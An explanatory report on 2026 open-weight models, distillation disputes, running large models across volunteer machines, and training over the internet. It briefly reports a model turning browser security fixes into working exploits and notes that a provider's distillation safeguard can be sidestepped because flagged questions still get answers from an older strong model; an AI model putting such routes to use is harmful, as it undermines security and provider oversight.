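Artificial Analysis tests factual recall with AA-Omniscience, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and counts a refusal to answer as zero. In April, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored −45. Qwen's score means it answered at most 29% of the questions correctly. A larger Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, scored −30. GPT-5, which Qwen3.5 27B matched on the overall index, scored −10.

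The frontier is much further ahead on this test. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, the highest score up to then (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Inkling, a large open-weight model from Thinking Machines, scored 40% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

One reason to expect this is that a model's parameters can hold only a limited amount of information. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and measured how much they could recall. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. John Morris and colleagues (2025) tested memorization of random strings and found a higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter.

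At 2 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model can hold 6.8 GB of facts. K3 could hold about 700 GB by the same rule, or less if its 4-bit experts store facts less efficiently. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies contains about 48 bits (a date and place of birth, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work), so the small model would have room for more than a billion of them. In practice it would hold fewer, because the same weights must also hold grammar, programming languages and everything else the model can do, and because most facts appear far fewer than 100 times in the training text.

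Distillation does little to change this. R1's 800,000 examples trained its student models to work through problems, but a set of that size can include only a small fraction of R1's knowledge. A student with limited capacity would have to lose some of its existing knowledge to store the rest of R1's.

A small model can look facts up instead, either on the internet or in files on its own disk. That is good enough for many tasks, although the model has to know what to search for. Alibaba has also moved part of the model itself to disk. *Alibaba's latest Qwen 4 model lowers the barrier for local AI* (Downing, 2026) describes a model with 57 billion parameters, 20 billion of them in a table indexed by short runs of tokens. With that table on a solid-state disk, the 4-bit version needs 21 to 25 GB of combined graphics and system memory. The whole model would need 31 GB by Epoch AI's figure of 0.54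 bytes per parameter. A table like this should suit a disk far better than K3's experts do, because the model looks up only a few entries for each token instead of reading gigabytes of weights. It is too early to say how much the table improves factual recall.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

Whatever the frontier does, the price of any given ability keeps falling. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast. They collected the lowest price at which anyone sold each model between April 2024 and October 2025, and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark. This matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. They then estimated how the price changes over time for models with the same score:

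log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × (score, on a logit scale) + c × time

Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, so an evaluation that cost $100 would cost $1 to $4 two years later. Some of this fall came from cheaper chips and some from sellers cutting their margins. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues used only open-weight models, which many companies compete to sell, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They attributed the remaining fall, a factor of about 3 per year, to better algorithms.

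The price fell by a factor of 31 per year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but by a factor of only 1.7 for the lowest. The estimate for software engineering rests on 21 data points and is so uncertain that it is compatible with no progress.

These figures measure price, which can fall even if the smallest installation that can run the model stays the same, for example when a new model is as large as the old one but uses fewer of its parameters per token. The April scores allow a rough comparison of memory. In July 2025 Alibaba's best open-weight model had 235 billion parameters and scored 30 on the index. Nine months later the company's 27-billion-parameter model scored 42, so the memory needed for a score of 30 had fallen by a factor of about nine or more. Tuning for benchmarks may account for part of that drop.

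A small model isn't always cheaper either. Qwen3.8-27B costs $3.53 per task on the new Artificial Analysis index when rented from a cloud service. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55, nearly three times Qwen's score, and cost $1.27 per task in October. Qwen's low memory needs matter most to people who want to own their model, or who have to because nobody will sell them access to a better one.

### Who gains from efficiency

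Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that the largest companies need not lose their advantage as a given ability gets cheaper every year, because efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given ability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the largest companies, gets more from the computing power they already have.

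Suppose an ability costs $5 million to develop, and efficiency improves fivefold in a year. A group with $1 million can then afford to develop it, while a company with $1 billion can build something that would have cost $5 billion a year earlier and that nobody has had before. The largest owners therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and have some time to prepare before those abilities spread.

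The results of 2026 fit this fairly well. A gaming card can now do what only data centers could do in 2025, at least on public tests, while the best models have opened a large lead on new and harder tests. Distillation adds to the access effect because the student's developer benefits from the teacher's training without paying for it.

Pilz, Heim and Brown recognize that the lead is worth less where performance has a ceiling. Once a model can do a task perfectly, extra computing power doesn't help, and those behind catch up. The lead is also worth less against harm that requires only a fixed level of skill. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. An attacker who can do that doesn't need the best model. The defender needs to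 install the fix faster, and a better model helps only if somebody uses it for that purpose. GLM-5.3 is too large for a gaming card, but if the pattern of the past two years continues, a model that fits on one will probably have the same skill within a year or so.

### The 2026 disputes over distillation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their models' output to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That same month, OpenAI made similar complaints about DeepSeek to the US Congress, and Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning.

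These counts come from companies with a commercial interest, and they don't show how much of the output was used in training or how much it helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the examples it used to train small models on R1's output, but 150 times as many as the Stanford group needed. Even at 2,000 tokens each, all 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 15.5 trillion Moonshot used to train K2. Copying on this scale could improve particular skills, such as programming or tool use, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still had to train large models of their own.

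The companies that own the teacher models have responded to distillation. Since 2024, OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning and shown users a summary, which removes the most useful part of a training example. Anthropic said it would look for suspicious patterns of use, check accounts more strictly and share what it found with other companies. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also has safeguards against questions related to distillation, hacking, biology and chemistry. When a safeguard triggers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead.

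This makes the service somewhat worse for honest users. Artificial Analysis found that the older model replaced the newer one on about 8% of its test tasks, mostly scientific questions, though it didn't separate the distillation safeguard from the others. The protection is also partial, because someone whose questions trigger the safeguard still gets answers from Opus 4.8, a very good teacher model that scored 56 on the index in July, against 60 for Fable 5.

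MiniMax's behavior suggests that developers value access to the newest teacher. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Once trained, a student model can run without its teacher, but it also stops improving, so a developer relying on this method has to return to a better teacher to keep up.

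The better teacher can be an open-weight model. Thinking Machines used data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final training of Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A developer with a copy of an open-weight teacher can use all three forms of distillation, and no one can cut off its access. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the closed frontier, so a complete ban on distilling closed models would at first set such a developer back by about three months.

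The delay might grow. Moonshot is one of the three companies Anthropic accused, and if it did train its models partly on Claude's answers, some of what Inkling learned from K2.5 came indirectly from Claude. Cutting off access to closed teacher models would then slow the open ones too, and eventually their students. The size of the slowdown depends on how much Moonshot relied on Claude, which only Moonshot knows. The cutoff would not affect student models that people have already downloaded.

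## One model split among computers on the internet

A single gaming card can run a 27-billion-parameter model, but Kimi K3 at its original precision would fill the memory of 49. Almost nobody owns that many cards, but many people own one, and strangers could pool theirs over the internet, with each card holding some of K3's layers. Volunteers have done this with smaller models since 2022.

### The path of one token

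The best-known system is Petals, a free program from researchers at Yandex, Hugging Face and several universities. They built it for BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters that takes up about 350 GB at 16 bits. As *Petals* (2022) describes, the user's program first finds a chain of servers that together hold all the layers. The user's computer keeps only the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers and back. It sends the newest token's list to the first server, which runs its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on. The last server returns its result to the user's computer, which picks the next token and repeats the process.

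Each server keeps the KV cache for its own layers, so only the newest token has to travel. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, put the message at 24 KB for a model of about this size (12,288 numbers at 16 bits). Petals rounds the numbers to 8 bits, which halves it. A 100 Mbit/s connection sends 12 KB in a millisecond, but even the smallest message takes tens of milliseconds to cross an ocean. A lone user therefore waits mostly for delay, and extra bandwidth hardly helps. The speeds for BLOOM show this:

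| Servers | Bandwidth | Round-trip delay | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 data center cards (A100) | 1 Gbit/s | under 5 ms | 1.71 |
| The same | 100 Mbit/s | under 5 ms | 1.66 |
| The same | 100 Mbit/s | 100 ms | 1.23 |
| 12 smaller virtual servers | 100 Mbit/s | under 5 ms | 1.24 |
| The same | 100 Mbit/s | 100 ms | 0.57 |
| 14 real servers in Europe and North America | 100–1,000 Mbit/s | varied | 0.83 |

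Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth reduced the three cards' speed by 3%. The longer delay added 0.2 seconds per token with three servers and 0.95 seconds with twelve, because every extra server adds a hop. The linked Macs in one room avoided this problem because their delays were under 50 microseconds.

The 14 real servers still ran BLOOM more than four times as fast as one person could by keeping the model in ordinary memory and copying it to a single card for every token, even at the best speed Borzunov and colleagues calculated for that method. This comparison favors Petals because BLOOM is a dense model. A mixture-of-experts model like K3 is not nearly as slow to run from one computer's memory or disk.

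### How Parallax plans the chain

Petals lets each server choose its own layers. A newcomer takes the stretch of consecutive layers where it would raise the group's total speed the most. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARALLAX*, argue that this leaves good cards underused because nobody plans for the group as a whole. Their program, Parallax, first decides how many copies of the model to build and which machines hold which layers. It keeps each copy within one region, and for every possible number of copies it looks for the arrangement with the fewest machines. Then it picks the number with the highest score:

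score = (copies)^α ÷ (computing time + machines per copy × delay per hop)

The setting α determines how much an extra copy is worth compared with a faster answer. Suppose a model has 60 layers and six machines can hold 40, 20, 20, 20, 10 and 10 of them. One copy needs two machines. Two copies need all six, or three each on average. With 60 ms of computing and 30 ms per hop, at α = 1 one copy scores 1/120 and two copies score 2/150, so Parallax builds two. At α = 0.2 it builds just one copy, which answers faster. Within each copy, it then shifts layers from slow cards to fast ones as far as the fast cards' memory allows.

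In the second step, when a request arrives, Parallax finds the quickest path from the first layer to the last, which may start in one copy of the model and finish in another. It uses measurements that each machine publishes every second or two, showing how long it takes per layer and how far it is from the others. A busy machine has longer times, so Parallax routes new requests around it. Planning the layout for 256 cards takes less than 10 milliseconds.

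Tong and colleagues tested Parallax by running Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on five RTX 5090s and two RTX 4090s with an average delay of 10 ms. Parallax handled 1.58 times as many requests on average as HexGen, an earlier system that fixes its layout in advance. In its best result, Parallax completed 0.40 requests per second, compared with 0.11 for HexGen, but that is only one answer every 2.5 seconds from seven gaming cards. The machines were in data centers, and the paper describes no compression of the traffic between them, so home computers would probably do worse.

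### How BloomBee reduces the traffic

*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) covers home connections and gives their typical speeds as 20 to 500 Mbit/s. The paper's program, BloomBee, extends Petals and is designed to maximize total output on work that can wait, such as processing a large set of documents.

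Bandwidth matters much more when a server handles many requests together. For LLaMA-30B, an older Meta model, one token's message is 13 KB, so a batch of 32 requests sends 416 KB at every hop. When Petals ran on machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, sending took 58 ms per hop, more than half the total time.

BloomBee therefore includes sending time when it estimates how long each possible division of the layers would take, and it picks the fastest. A machine with a slow connection may get no layers at all, because the extra hop would add more time than its card saves. BloomBee can also move the KV cache to a machine's ordinary memory, which leaves room on the card for more layers. In one test, this shortened the chain from three cards to two, and at 20 Mbit/s the two cards produced 22% more output than the three had.

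It also splits the 32 requests into smaller groups. The card works on one group while the previous group's results are being sent, so each step takes as long as the slower of computing and sending, instead of the sum of both. At 20 Mbit/s this raised output by 40%.

BloomBee's compression is lossless. Each number in a message has two bytes. The first holds the sign, the rough size and the leading digits, and it repeats often, while the second is close to random. BloomBee groups all the first bytes together so that a standard compressor can find the repetition. This cut the size of data from LLaMA-13B by 54%, compared with 31% for the standard compressor alone, but the reduction was only 25% in the main test on LLaMA-30B. Petals' rounding saves more but slightly changes the numbers.

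Speculative decoding more than tripled K3's speed for a single user in a data center, but it can slow down a model split over the internet. Each candidate token makes the message longer, and with 32 requests the extra sending time can exceed the time saved. At 250 Mbit/s, speculative decoding lowered output from 95 tokens per second to 75, even after BloomBee had discarded 60% of the candidates. BloomBee therefore turns it off on slow connections.

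The table gives total output for LLaMA-30B with 32 requests at once. Helix is another research system for unequal machines.

| Test | BloomBee | Petals | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three RTX 5090s, slowed to 20 Mbit/s | 67 tokens/s | 38 | 46 |
| Cards in California, New Jersey and Canada, 280–643 Mbit/s | 108 tokens/s | 89 | 66 |

In the three-site test, each of the 32 requests advanced at 3.4 tokens per second. The model has about a hundredth of K3's parameters.

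### Kimi K3 on gaming cards

K3's weights take up 1,561 GB, so storing them takes at least 49 machines with 32 GB each. If each hop from one machine to the next takes 30 ms, including the small amount of computing, one token takes 49 × 0.03 ≈ 1.5 seconds.

That is a lower limit, because K3's layers don't divide neatly among 32 GB cards. By the dimensions in *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the routed experts of one layer take up 15.7 GB and the whole layer about 17 GB, so a card can hold only one such layer. Keeping the layers whole takes 92 machines, since the first layer has no routed experts and can share a card with the second. A token then takes 2.8 seconds. A 64 GB MacBook running K3 from its disk at 3 bits per weight needs about 1.7 seconds, so its owner would gain no speed by using the 92 machines instead.

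Compressing the model speeds it up by reducing the number of hops between machines. Three layers of Unsloth's 861 GB version of K3 fit on one card, which cuts the chain to 31 machines and the time per token to 0.9 seconds.

The computers running K3 also have to send each other unusually long messages. Moonshot AI designed K3 so that each layer can use the token's original numbers and summaries of earlier blocks of layers, and each computer has to pass all of these to the next. By the last block they amount to nine lists of 7,168 numbers, or 129 KB per token at 16 bits per number. Sending that over a 100 Mbit/s connection takes 10 ms.

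Meanwhile the cards do almost nothing. Each one spends about a millisecond on a user's token and then waits nearly three seconds for that user's next one. Other users' tokens can fill the gap until the connections are full. At 100 Mbit/s, a machine near the end of the chain can pass on at most 97 tokens per second:

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
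| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 36 |
| 270 | 0.36 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 97 |

With 1 Gbit/s connections, a thousand users would together get 360 tokens per second, in the same range as the 541 that eight GB300 chips generated for coding agents. But each user would wait 2.8 seconds per token, so a 1,000-token answer would take 46 minutes.

Splitting K3 by experts instead would be slower still, because a token would need two exchanges in each of the 92 expert layers. At 30 ms each, the 184 exchanges would take 5.5 seconds. The 16 experts chosen in each layer would typically sit on about 14 different machines, and the layer can't finish until the slowest one replies. If one message in a hundred arrived late, about a quarter of the layers would be delayed. In a chain split by layers, the same rate of late messages would delay only about one hop per token.

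### When a machine leaves

When a volunteer shuts down a computer, the part of the KV cache it held for each current conversation is lost, and the rest of the chain can't continue without it. In Petals, the user's computer therefore keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each server. If a server disconnects, it finds another one with the same layers and sends it the copy, which the new server uses to rebuild the cache.

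Borzunov and colleagues simulated failures with a small version of BLOOM on four cards. When one message in a thousand failed, a system that started over after each failure slowed from 15.5 to 0.48 tokens per second on a 1,024-token text. Petals' method slowed only from 10.7 to 7.8.

Recovery would take much longer with K3 because its messages are large. In an 8,000-token conversation, a replacement near the end of the chain would need up to 1 GB of data, which takes 83 seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s. If each of the 92 machines left once a day on average, one would leave about every 16 minutes, or about three during a 1,000-token answer. Copying the cache itself to a spare machine in advance would require sending less data, because for most of K3's layers the cache is a summary of about 6 MB per conversation, whatever the length.

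Recovery also requires that somebody else holds the missing layers. Suppose each machine is online 90% of the time, independently of the others:

| Machines holding each layer | Machines in total | Chance that every layer is available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 0.006% |
| 2 | 184 | 40% |
| 3 | 276 | 91% |
| 4 | 368 | 99% |

Both Petals and Parallax reassign machines when some layers have too few hosts, and Parallax replans the whole layout if a layer has none. But a machine that takes on a new K3 layer must first load its 17 GB of weights, which take 23 minutes to download at 100 Mbit/s. A volunteer could avoid the download by keeping several layers on disk, which is much cheaper than a card's memory.

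### Dishonest operators and private text

A server's operator could return made-up numbers, or run a more heavily compressed version of the layers to save memory. Petals lets the user's computer and the next server compare checksums, short codes calculated from the data, to confirm that they received the same result. This doesn't catch a server that sends both of them the same wrong numbers.

To catch a wrong calculation, someone has to repeat it. The user's computer already has each server's inputs and outputs, so it can send an input to a second server with the same layers and compare the results. Over 500 tokens, checking a random 1% of a server's work would have a more than 99% chance of catching a server that falsified every token, but only a 5% chance if it falsified one token in a hundred. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the comparison has to allow small differences,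 and a dishonest server could keep its changes small enough to pass. Two servers with the same owner could also confirm each other's false results. Tong and colleagues mention a proposal called SAKSHI that would use a blockchain to reward volunteers and verify their work.

Privacy is harder to protect. The user's computer sends each token as a list of numbers, which the first server's operator can turn back into text by looking it up in a table that anyone can download with the model's weights. This reveals both the prompt and the answer, because each new token goes back through the chain. Later servers in a BLOOM chain receive numbers that earlier layers have already mixed, which are harder to decode. In K3, the token's original numbers accompany it to every layer, so all 92 operators could read the whole conversation.

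A cloud company can read its customers' text too, but the customers know which company it is and can hold it to a contract. Borzunov and colleagues acknowledge that privacy is a limitation of their system. A group of universities that trust one another could run a closed chain, which would solve most of the privacy problem but have far fewer machines.

Few people seem to use shared models of this kind, though there seems to be no reliable count. Borzunov and colleagues tested Petals with at most twelve users at once, and Chen and colleagues report several real deployments of BloomBee but don't name them. BLOOM-176B is the largest model with published speeds from a real network of volunteers. Petals' developers later added support for the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which is about a seventh of K3's size. Volunteers have had more ambitious results training models over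 the internet, where no user is waiting for each token.

A copy shared among many computers is also easier to shut down than separate copies on the same number of computers. The computers sharing a copy have to announce which layers they hold so that users can find them, and a government could join an open network and collect the same list. If three computers held each layer, blocking the three that held any one layer would stop the model until others had loaded that layer.

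### Reading in one data center and writing in another

Companies can divide the work over long distances with far less waiting if they separate prefill from decode. One data center processes the prompt (prefill) and sends the resulting KV cache to another, which generates the answer (decode). Both hold all the model's layers, so they send the cache over the internet once per request instead of exchanging data for every token.

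*PDD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried this with the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-pro. It used 344 H100s mainly for prefill and 256 H200s, which have more and faster memory, for most of the decoding. Two 10 Gbit/s lines connected the sites. The workload came from agents, whose prompts are mostly text the model has already read, so on average the second site already held 90% of the cache.

When a request contained a lot of new text, sending its cache could still take almost 20 seconds. So Wang and colleagues let some of the H100s at the first site start generating the answer during the transfer. The H200s then received the tokens generated so far, computed the cache for those tokens themselves, and took over. Sending 100 tokens takes 1.5 KB, compared with 4.6 MB for their cache. The H100s generated only 6% of the output.

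| Arrangement | Median wait for the first token | Wait that one request in ten exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Two sites, no early start | 6.7 s | 18.3 s |
| Two sites, early start | 4.2 s | 9.8 s |
| One site with 704 H100s | 3.9 s | 10.4 s |

The two sites handled 11.5 requests per second, compared with 9.0 at the single site, and 32–38% more requests per dollar. Much of the gain probably comes from the H200s, which the single site didn't have. One data center with both kinds of chips might do as well, but Wang and colleagues argue that building one is expensive and inflexible, while many companies could connect existing clusters.

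*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), an earlier design from Moonshot and researchers at Tsinghua University, sends requests with a lot of unread text to a remote site and handles the others locally. This suits models with small caches. With the cache at 8 bits, K3's cache and summaries for a 64K-token prompt come to about 1.3 GB, which a 10 Gbit/s line carries in about a second. The cache for the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section would be 21 GB and take 17 seconds. On a 100 Mbit/s home connection, even K3's cache would take almost two minutes.

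This method doesn't help volunteers much, because each site needs enough chips to hold the whole model. It could matter for export controls, since a company that can't buy enough of one chip can use another kind alongside it. Wang and colleagues measured one unnamed vendor's chip at 81% of the H100's speed in prefill and 210% in decode. A company with many such chips could use them to write answers and save its scarcer Nvidia chips for reading prompts, even if the two kinds were in different cities.

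## Covenant-72B and Orion-100B: training over the internet

All the machines described so far run a model that someone else trained. Their owners can keep it for as long as the hardware lasts, but it never improves, and newer models soon surpass it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch capabilities index, Claude Fable 5, from June, scored 169.9, and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model at the start of December, scored 179.4. Kimi K3 was slightly behind Fable 5 when Moonshot released it in July. Anyone who downloaded K3 then and was still using it in December had a model that was probably about ten points behind Fable 5.2.

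Owners who want to keep up depend on a developer continuing to publish weights, unless they can train models themselves. Several groups are trying to train models on machines connected only by the internet. If they succeed at a large scale, a government will no longer be able to find every developer of a capable model by watching the big data centers.

### Eight days for one update

The usual way to train on many machines is data parallelism. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of a batch of text. It then calculates a gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, the direction and size of the change that would improve the model's predictions. Before starting the next batch, the machines average their gradients and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical.

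Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would take over a home connection that uploads 60 million bits per second. The example is DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 32 bits for each number in the gradient. Each machine has to send one full set of numbers and receive another:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days

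DeepSeek's training took about 235,000 updates, so the transfers alone would take more than 5,000 years. Most home connections download faster than they upload, which might halve that time. At this speed, machines could synchronize a model of at most about 600 million parameters within ten minutes.

### How DiLoCo cuts the number of exchanges

DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, has the machines exchange updates much less often. One round goes like this:

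1. Every machine starts with the same weights.
2. Each trains alone on its own text for many steps, for example 100, and changes its copy after every step. These are the inner steps.
3. Each subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference, called a pseudo-gradient, sums up everything it learned in the round.
4. The machines exchange these differences, average them, and apply the average to the starting weights. This is the outer step, and it gives them all the same weights again.

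Suppose a weight starts a round at 0.500, and three machines finish the round with it at 0.520, 0.530 and 0.480. The average change is +0.010, so all three begin the next round at 0.510.

Epoch AI reports that Douillard and colleagues ran up to 500 inner steps per round with only a small loss in quality, which cuts traffic by a factor of up to 500. Quality drops because each machine's copy of the model drifts toward fitting its own text, and an average of the drifted copies is usually worse than a single copy trained on all the text.

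Spreading training over eight machines instead of one lowers the model's quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 machines would need six times as much compute as a single data center to train an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and it does go far beyond the eight machines measured.

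### Compression and error feedback

Even one exchange per round is a lot of data for a large model. SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo, reduces it by sending only the largest changes. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and, for the 64 that changed most in each block, sends a 2-bit value and a 12-bit position, since 12 bits are enough to number 4,096 places. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, 146 times less than the 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits needed to send every change at 32 bits per weight. Positions take up most of the remaining data. A more compact encoding could reduce them to about 7.4 bits each, but it would take too long to compute.

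Throwing away 63 of every 64 changes would ruin the training if they were lost for good. Many weights need to move a little in the same direction round after round, and they would never make the cut. So each machine keeps a record of what it hasn't sent and adds it to the next round's changes, a method called error feedback:

total = 0.95 × leftover + new change

new leftover = total − what was sent

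Here is a weight that needs to change by 0.001 every round, in a block where only changes above 0.003 get through:

| Round | Carried over | New change | Total | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | no |
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | no |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0010 | 0.0029 | no |
| 4 | 0.0027 | 0.0010 | 0.0037 | yes |

The change arrives three rounds late and slightly smaller, because the leftover is multiplied by 0.95 each round. The error from 2-bit rounding is also added to the leftover.

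### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI released in March 2026, is the largest model anyone has finished training over the internet. It is a dense model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Anyone with a server containing eight B200 chips could contribute without asking permission. At least 70 different participants, or peers, took part over the run. Each round used the work of at most 20 of them, and 16.9 on average.

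The hardware requirement comes from data parallelism, in which every peer has to hold the whole model. Training also takes far more memory than running the model. A common setup stores the weights, the gradient and several running averages, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,150 GB for this model. Eight B200s have about 1,550 GB. The error-feedback record also needs space, so the software moves it off the chips during the inner steps and brings it back for the exchange.

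In each round, a peer trained alone for 20 minutes, which covered 30 inner steps. It then uploaded its compressed update to storage run by the American company Cloudflare, and everyone downloaded the chosen updates from there. One update comes to:

72 billion ÷ 4,096 × 896 bits = 15.75 billion bits, or about 2 GB

Uncompressed, it would be 288 GB and take almost six hours to upload at 110 Mbit/s, the upload limit that Lidin and colleagues assume.

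Covenant-72B reports that an exchange took 70 seconds on average, which left the chips computing 94.5% of the time. That doesn't fit the connection speeds it gives. Uploading 2 GB at 110 Mbit/s takes 143 seconds. Each of the 20 peers must then download the other 19 updates, a total of 37 GB, which takes another ten minutes at the stated 500 Mbit/s. At these speeds, the chips would be computing only 62% of the time. Downloading 37 GB within 70 seconds takes more than 4 Gbit/s, so the peers probably had fast data-center connections rather than home ones.

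Still, the method removes most of the bandwidth problem. With Covenant's settings, a peer training DeepSeek-V3 over a 60 Mbit/s connection would upload 18 GB every 30 updates. Each upload would take 41 minutes, and all the uploads together would take about seven months. Downloads would add to this, and each peer would need about seven eight-chip B200 servers to hold the model during training.

### Strangers' work

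A peer that nobody has vetted might send random numbers, copy someone else's update, or skip the training. Covenant AI used a program called a validator to check the updates. It measured the model's error on a small sample of text, applied one peer's update, and measured the error again. Each peer also had its own assigned text. If an update reduced the error more on other text than on the assigned text, the peer had probably not done its own work and received a negative score. The validator tested only some of the peers in each round and kept a running ranking of all peers. To stop any one peer from dominating the average, the system also scaled each update relative to the median size.

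Peers with good scores earned cryptocurrency on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates and 16.9 had theirs used, so almost a third of the work was wasted. Some of this surplus was deliberate, because spare peers could replace those that left. Even so, the organizers had to lengthen the training schedule when too few people took part.

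The run was less decentralized than one would guess from its list of participants. All the updates passed through Cloudflare's storage, and a validator decided which ones were used. A court order to Cloudflare could have interrupted the training, though the organizers could presumably have switched to another storage company within days.

### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compare Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centers, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and the research group LLM360's K2 (unrelated to Moonshot's K2). The table also includes INTELLECT-1, an earlier model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet.

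| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 (10B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad exam) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 32.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% | 44.8% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 70.3% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% | 63.3% |
| Training compute, in FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² |

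Covenant AI then trained the model further for conversation, outside the network, and the results were more uneven. The chat version scored 26.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 19.1% for LLM360's chat model and 10.7% for Meta's. It scored 55.0% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, below LLM360's 69.8% and Meta's 63.2%.

So Covenant-72B is about as good as the centrally trained models, and it used slightly less compute than one and a little over half as much as the other. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to choose much better training text, which may hide a loss in quality from the training method. Training the same model on the same text in one place would be a cleaner test, but Lidin and colleagues mention such comparisons only at small scale.

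Covenant-72B is weak by 2026 standards and far less capable than Kimi K3. Its MMLU score is about the same as the 67.15% that Unsloth measured for Google's Gemma 3 12B, a model one-sixth its size, although the test settings may differ.

The training cost was modest, though. At the reported batch sizes, 1.1 trillion tokens take about 5,500 rounds, or 80 days. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the rent for an eight-B200 server at about $50 an hour. At that rate, the updates used in training cost about $1.6 million, and all the submitted work cost about $2.4 million. A single company could have rented the same servers in one building for that money, without the compression, the validator or the unused work.

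### Orion-100B

Few people own an eight-B200 server. Macrocosmos, another company working on Bittensor, wants to let people join with a single card. Its system, IOTA, splits the model's layers across machines, as Petals does to run a model. In training, each piece of text passes forward through the chain of machines, and then the gradients pass back from the last layer to the first.

This adds traffic at every hop, but it slows large models less than small ones. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data passed between machines but quadruples the arithmetic in each layer, so the machines spend a larger share of their time computing.

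In June 2026, Macrocosmos rented 48 Nvidia A100s, older data center cards with 80 GB of memory each, in five American data centers to train Orion-100B. The cards held three copies of the 100-billion-parameter model, each split across 16 cards. Cruz reports that the messages between cards would normally have been 140.6 MB each. The company cut them to 2.2 MB by changing the model's design so that each card passes only a short list of numbers to the next. Over a 60 Mbit/s home connection, a message of that size would take 0.3 seconds to send instead of 19.

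Cruz calls this compression lossless. The model learns with the narrow connection in place from the start, so nothing is rounded off afterward. But a layer that can pass on only a sixty-fourth as many numbers might limit what the model can learn, and the run was far too short to show whether it does.

The three copies used a form of DiLoCo with about ten inner steps per round. Because each card holds only its own layers, the sixteen groups of three can synchronize at the same time. Each round took 100 minutes of training and 22 minutes of synchronizing.

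During the 100 minutes of training in each round, Orion ran about 65% as fast as the same cards would in one place with fast links. Including synchronization, it was about 53% as fast. Cruz expects 100 inner steps per round to reduce synchronization to about 2% of the time. That seems reasonable given the DiLoCo results, but nobody has tried it on this system.

Macrocosmos stopped the Orion run after about two days to save money, before the model was finished. It had trained on 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant's total. At the measured speed, the 48 cards would need nearly five years to process as many tokens as Covenant did, though running more copies of the model would shorten that.

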